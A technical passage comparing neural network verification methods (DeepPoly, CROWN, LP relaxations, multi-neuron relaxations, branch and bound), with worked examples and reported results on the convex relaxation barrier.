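DeepPoly has rules for max-pooling and floating-point rounding, neither of which the CROWN paper provides. Singh and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested only fully connected ones. CROWN handles any activation function that can be bounded by two lines, and Zhang and colleagues work through arctan as an example. It can also use quadratic bounds, though Zhang and colleagues choose these to keep the final optimisation convex.

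Sigmoid and tanh are where "identical" stops being accurate. When the input interval contains 0, DeepPoly draws two parallel lines. CROWN draws an upper line from the left end of the curve that touches the curve further right, and a lower line from the right end that touches it further left. It finds each point of contact by binary search. For the sigmoid on $[-1,2]$, the points of contact are near $x = 0.49$ and $x = -0.92$. At $x = 0$, where the sigmoid is 0.5, the bounds are

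$$
\text{CROWN: } [0.473,\ 0.505], \qquad \text{DeepPoly: } [0.374,\ 0.671].
$$

CROWN's lines are much closer to the curve in the middle of the interval. But at $x=2$, its upper line reaches 0.976, while the sigmoid is only 0.881. If DeepPoly used this line, it would have to widen the stored output interval to satisfy its domain invariant. CROWN doesn't need to do this because it stores intervals only for the inputs of activation functions.

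### What happens at a tie

When $u = -l$, the area rule ties between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and DeepPoly takes $\lambda = 0$. Zhang and colleagues take $\lambda = 1$ whenever $u \ge |l|$, which includes ties. Balauca and colleagues call the methods identical, but the rule they give matches DeepPoly's at ties.

Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, whose weights are long decimals. In the 12-variable example, though, $x_3$ and $x_4$ both range over $[-2,2]$, so CROWN's rule gives

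$$x_3 \le x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1, \qquad x_4 \le x_6 \le 0.5\,x_4 + 1.$$

The lower bound of $x_7$ is now $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1 \ge -2$, and its upper bound is still 3. The ReLU on $x_7$ was stable before and is now unstable. Its positive side is longer, so the area rule picks $\lambda = 1$ here too, and

$$x_7 \le x_9 \le 0.6\,x_7 + 1.2.$$

The margin is $x_{13} = x_9 + 1$, as before. Back-substitution gives

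$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{13} &\ge x_7 + 1 \ge x_3 + x_4 + 1 = 2x_1 + 1 \ge -1,\\
x_{13} &\le 0.6\,x_7 + 2.2 \le 0.6\,(x_1 + 2) + 2.2 \le 4.
\end{aligned}
$$

| Variable | $\lambda = 0$ at ties | $\lambda = 1$ at ties |
|---|---|---|
| $x_5$, $x_6$ | $[0,2]$ | $[-2,2]$ |
| $x_7$, $x_9$ | $[0,3]$ | $[-2,3]$ |
| $x_8$ | $[-2,2]$ | $[-3,3]$ |
| $x_{13}$ | $[1,4]$ | $[-1,4]$ |

The lower bound on the margin drops from 1 to $-1$, and the proof fails. DeepPoly narrowly avoids this failure. If the upper bound on $x_1$ is 1.01 instead of 1, DeepPoly's own rule gives $\lambda = 1$ for all three ReLUs on the path to the margin, and its lower bound is also $-1$.

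A proof may therefore fail simply because the analysis used the wrong slopes, so other slopes are worth trying before concluding that linear bounds are too coarse for the property.

### The linear program behind both methods

A verifier can avoid choosing a slope by keeping both lower lines and giving all the constraints to a linear-programming solver. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the resulting linear program to compare the linear methods of the time. The program minimises the margin subject to the network's affine equations, the input region and the exact triangle around each unstable ReLU. For a ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$, the triangle requires $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and that $y$ lie on or below the upper line. Each stable ReLU keeps its exact equation, either $y = z$ or $y = 0$.

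DeepPoly's lower line $\lambda z$ follows from the first two inequalities, so DeepPoly's constraints allow every point that the program allows, and possibly more. With the same $l$ and $u$, its lower bound therefore can't exceed the program's. Salman and colleagues call back-substitution a greedy way of bounding the program. The solver minimises over all neurons together and can use whichever lower line matters for the quantity being minimised, whereas back-substitution fixes one lower line per ReLU beforehand and then eliminates one layer at a time without revisiting those choices.

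For the earlier sum $\max(0,x) + \max(0,\,0.5-x)$, DeepPoly's lower bound was $-0.5$, while the program gives the exact minimum of $0.5$ because it contains both $y_1 \ge x$ and $y_2 \ge 0.5 - x$, which add up to $y_1 + y_2 \ge 0.5$. The tie rule also doesn't affect the program, which always proves a margin of at least 1 on the 12-variable network.

The drawback is computing time, since the program has no closed-form solution and an analysis must solve it twice for every neuron it bounds. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, cite an earlier comparison in which this approach was 34 to 1,523 times slower than Fast-Lin.

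### What the program still misses

The program's upper bound on the margin is 4, the same as DeepPoly's, although the true maximum is 3. DeepPoly's bound on $x_7$ was too high because of the point with $x_3 = x_4 = 1$ and $x_5 = x_6 = 1.5$. This point satisfies both lower lines of each ReLU, so keeping the second line doesn't exclude it.

To check quickly for this kind of looseness, Zhu and colleagues run the real network on the input where the relaxed problem reaches its optimum. If the real output equals the bound, the bound is exact. Here the relaxed maximum occurs at $x_1 = 1$, where the network's margin is 3 for every $x_2$, so the bound of 4 is at most 1 too high. They also add measures of this discrepancy to the training loss, which raised certified accuracy in all their experiments.

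The missing information is a relation between the two ReLUs. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay in the square, $x_3$ and $x_4$ satisfy $|x_3| + |x_4| \le 2$. On this diamond,

$$x_5 + x_6 \;\le\; 0.5\,x_3 + 0.5\,x_4 + 1.$$

The right-hand side equals $x_1 + 1$. The left-hand side is $2x_1$ if both ReLUs are active, $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$ if only one is, and 0 if neither is. None of these exceeds $x_1 + 1$, so the inequality holds. Adding the two single-neuron upper lines gives the weaker bound $x_1 + 2$. The joint inequality lowers the bound on $x_7$ to 2 and the bound on the margin to 3, and both bounds are exact.

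No inequality about $x_5$ and $x_3$ alone, or about $x_6$ and $x_4$ alone, can replace the joint inequality, because each triangle is already the smallest convex shape around its ReLU. The joint inequality also depends on knowing that $x_3$ and $x_4$ lie in the diamond. If we knew only their intervals, $x_3 = x_4 = 2$ would be possible, and the constant would have to be 2. The relaxation treats the inputs of a layer's activation functions as if they ranged over a box, which Salman and colleagues list as a source of looseness. Errors in early intervals also widen later ones, and each unstable ReLU adds its own error.

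### Measuring the barrier

Salman and colleagues wanted to know whether solving the program exactly would make linear verification tight in practice. They compared three methods:

- LP-ALL solves linear programs for the interval of every hidden neuron and again for the margins.
- LP-LAST takes the hidden intervals from a greedy method and solves programs only for the margins.
- LP-GREEDY solves no programs. It is a 2018 algorithm by Wong and Kolter, from the same family as DeepPoly but without the area rule.

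The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years. Part of the output is an upper bound on the robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong after some permitted change. For comparison, a PGD attack gives a lower bound. A mixed-integer solver, which represents each ReLU's on or off state exactly, gives the true value if it finishes within an hour per problem. These are some of the results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

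| Training | $\epsilon$ | PGD attack | Mixed-integer solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
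| With linear bounds | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

For the network with ordinary training, solving every program exactly (LP-ALL) at $\epsilon = 0.02$ removes between 35% and 40% of LP-GREEDY's excess over the true error, but the bound is still about twice the true value. For the network trained with linear bounds, LP-ALL removes nearly all the excess at $\epsilon = 0.3$, so the excess there came mainly from the greedy solution, and the triangles were almost tight enough.

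Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest $\epsilon$ that each method could certify, on ten images from each data set. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD found adversarial examples only at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. These factors may overstate the barrier, since a stronger attack could succeed at a smaller distance. The mixed-integer results don't have this weakness and also show a large gap.

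Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ and interval propagation because their constraints are never tighter than the triangles. Salman and colleagues also prove that several methods based on the dual optimisation problem, which had seemed potentially tighter, have the same optimum as the triangle relaxation.

LP-GREEDY uses different lower lines from DeepPoly, so the table doesn't measure the gap between DeepPoly and LP-ALL. On these networks, that gap could be smaller than LP-GREEDY's, given how much CROWN improved on Fast-Lin by changing only the lower line.

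### Which functions allow an exact analysis

Different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to analyse than others, so building or training the right network might avoid the barrier. Baader and colleagues asked which functions have a network that can be analysed precisely, meaning that the analysis returns the function's exact minimum and maximum on every input box. They considered only continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

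For functions of one variable, interval propagation can be precise for every monotone function, but an earlier result showed that it cannot be precise for some convex functions, such as $|x|$. DeepPoly can be precise for every monotone and every convex function, whether it always uses $\lambda = 0$ or always $\lambda = 1$. The triangle relaxation can also be precise for both classes, and for convex functions it is precise on an exponentially larger set of networks. Whether either relaxation can be precise for all piecewise linear functions of one variable was left open.

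With two variables, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function. No finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x,y)$ has a precise triangle analysis. The natural network is

$$\max(x,y) = y + \max(0,\, x-y).$$

On $[0,1] \times [0,1]$ the ReLU's input ranges over $[-1,1]$, so the upper line gives

$$\max(x,y) \le y + 0.5\,(x-y) + 0.5 = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,y + 0.5 \le 1.5,$$

while the true maximum is 1. This is an odd function to fail on. The maximum never decreases when $x$ or $y$ grows, so one can read its exact range off two corners of the box. DeepPoly's max-pooling rule also returns the correct interval, $[0,1]$, but the theorem covers only networks made of affine operations and ReLUs.

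The theorem rules out exact analysis but allows close approximation. Baader and colleagues cite a 2020 result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has an interval analysis within that tolerance of the function's true range. The result guarantees that such a network exists, but not that it is small or that training would find it.

### Relaxing several neurons together

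A multi-neuron relaxation includes joint inequalities like the one for $x_5 + x_6$. Gagandeep Singh and co-authors proposed the first such method, k-ReLU, in 2019. It relaxes up to $k$ unstable ReLUs in the same layer together. According to Baader and colleagues, multi-neuron relaxations can be precise for every piecewise linear function of one variable, using networks with a single hidden layer.

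Joint inequalities within a layer don't remove the barrier altogether, however. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study an idealised method that finds the smallest convex region for each whole layer, however many neurons it has. Their counterexample has two inputs in $[-1,1]$ and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ -x_1 - 1.5\,x_2 - 0.5),\\
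u_2 &= \max(0,\ -x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 - 0.5),\\
f &= |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,
\end{aligned}
$$

where further ReLUs compute the absolute values. The input $(-1,-1)$ produces $(u_1,u_2) = (2,0)$, and $(-1,1)$ produces $(0,2)$. Any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, $(1,1)$, where $f = 0$. But the network never reaches $(1,1)$. When $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both positive, their sum is $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. The true minimum of $f$ is therefore 1, while the relaxation can prove no lower bound above 0.

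Constraints from later layers can't exclude the midpoint, because each layer's relaxation is feasible for every point the previous one allows. The error also has no upper limit. For example, multiplying the output by 100 raises the true minimum to 100 but leaves the provable bound at 0 or below. Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers, and to sigmoid and tanh.

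Multi-neuron relaxations nevertheless have an advantage in principle. Mao and colleagues prove that one can make a layer-by-layer multi-neuron analysis of a network exact by adding a polynomial number of ReLUs, without changing the network's function. Baader and colleagues' result on $\max(x,y)$ shows that no such rewriting works for single-neuron relaxations. Splitting the input region can make either type exact, but the multi-neuron type needs fewer pieces.

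In practice, joint inequalities take much more time to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing them only for a few neurons and using single-neuron bounds for the rest. It chooses these few neurons using heuristics that verifiers already apply to find ReLUs with especially loose bounds.

### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers get past the barrier by splitting the problem and using bounds like DeepPoly's on each part. They usually use branch and bound, which Baader and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Bunel and colleagues. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that computes a linear lower bound on the margin, with an adjustable slope between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise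 the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one where its input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is linear in each, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier repeats this until it has settled every subproblem, and the running time depends heavily on which neurons it splits. Zhong and colleagues write that CROWN underlies many state-of-the-art verifiers, and Balauca and colleagues write that the leading verifiers have converged on similar approaches.

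A verifier can also split the input region. The proof failed on the 12-variable network with $\lambda = 1$ at ties, but it succeeds if the verifier cuts the range of $x_1$ in half. For $x_1 \in [0,1]$, both $x_3$ and $x_4$ range over $[-1,2]$, so the area rule gives $\lambda = 1$ and $x_7 \ge 2x_1 \ge 0$. For $x_1 \in [-1,0]$, both range over $[-2,1]$, so the rule gives $\lambda = 0$ and again $x_7 \ge 0$. The margin is at least 1 on each half, which proves the property on the whole square. The upper bound also improves, from 4 to about 3.67, because the shorter intervals bring the upper lines closer to the ReLUs.
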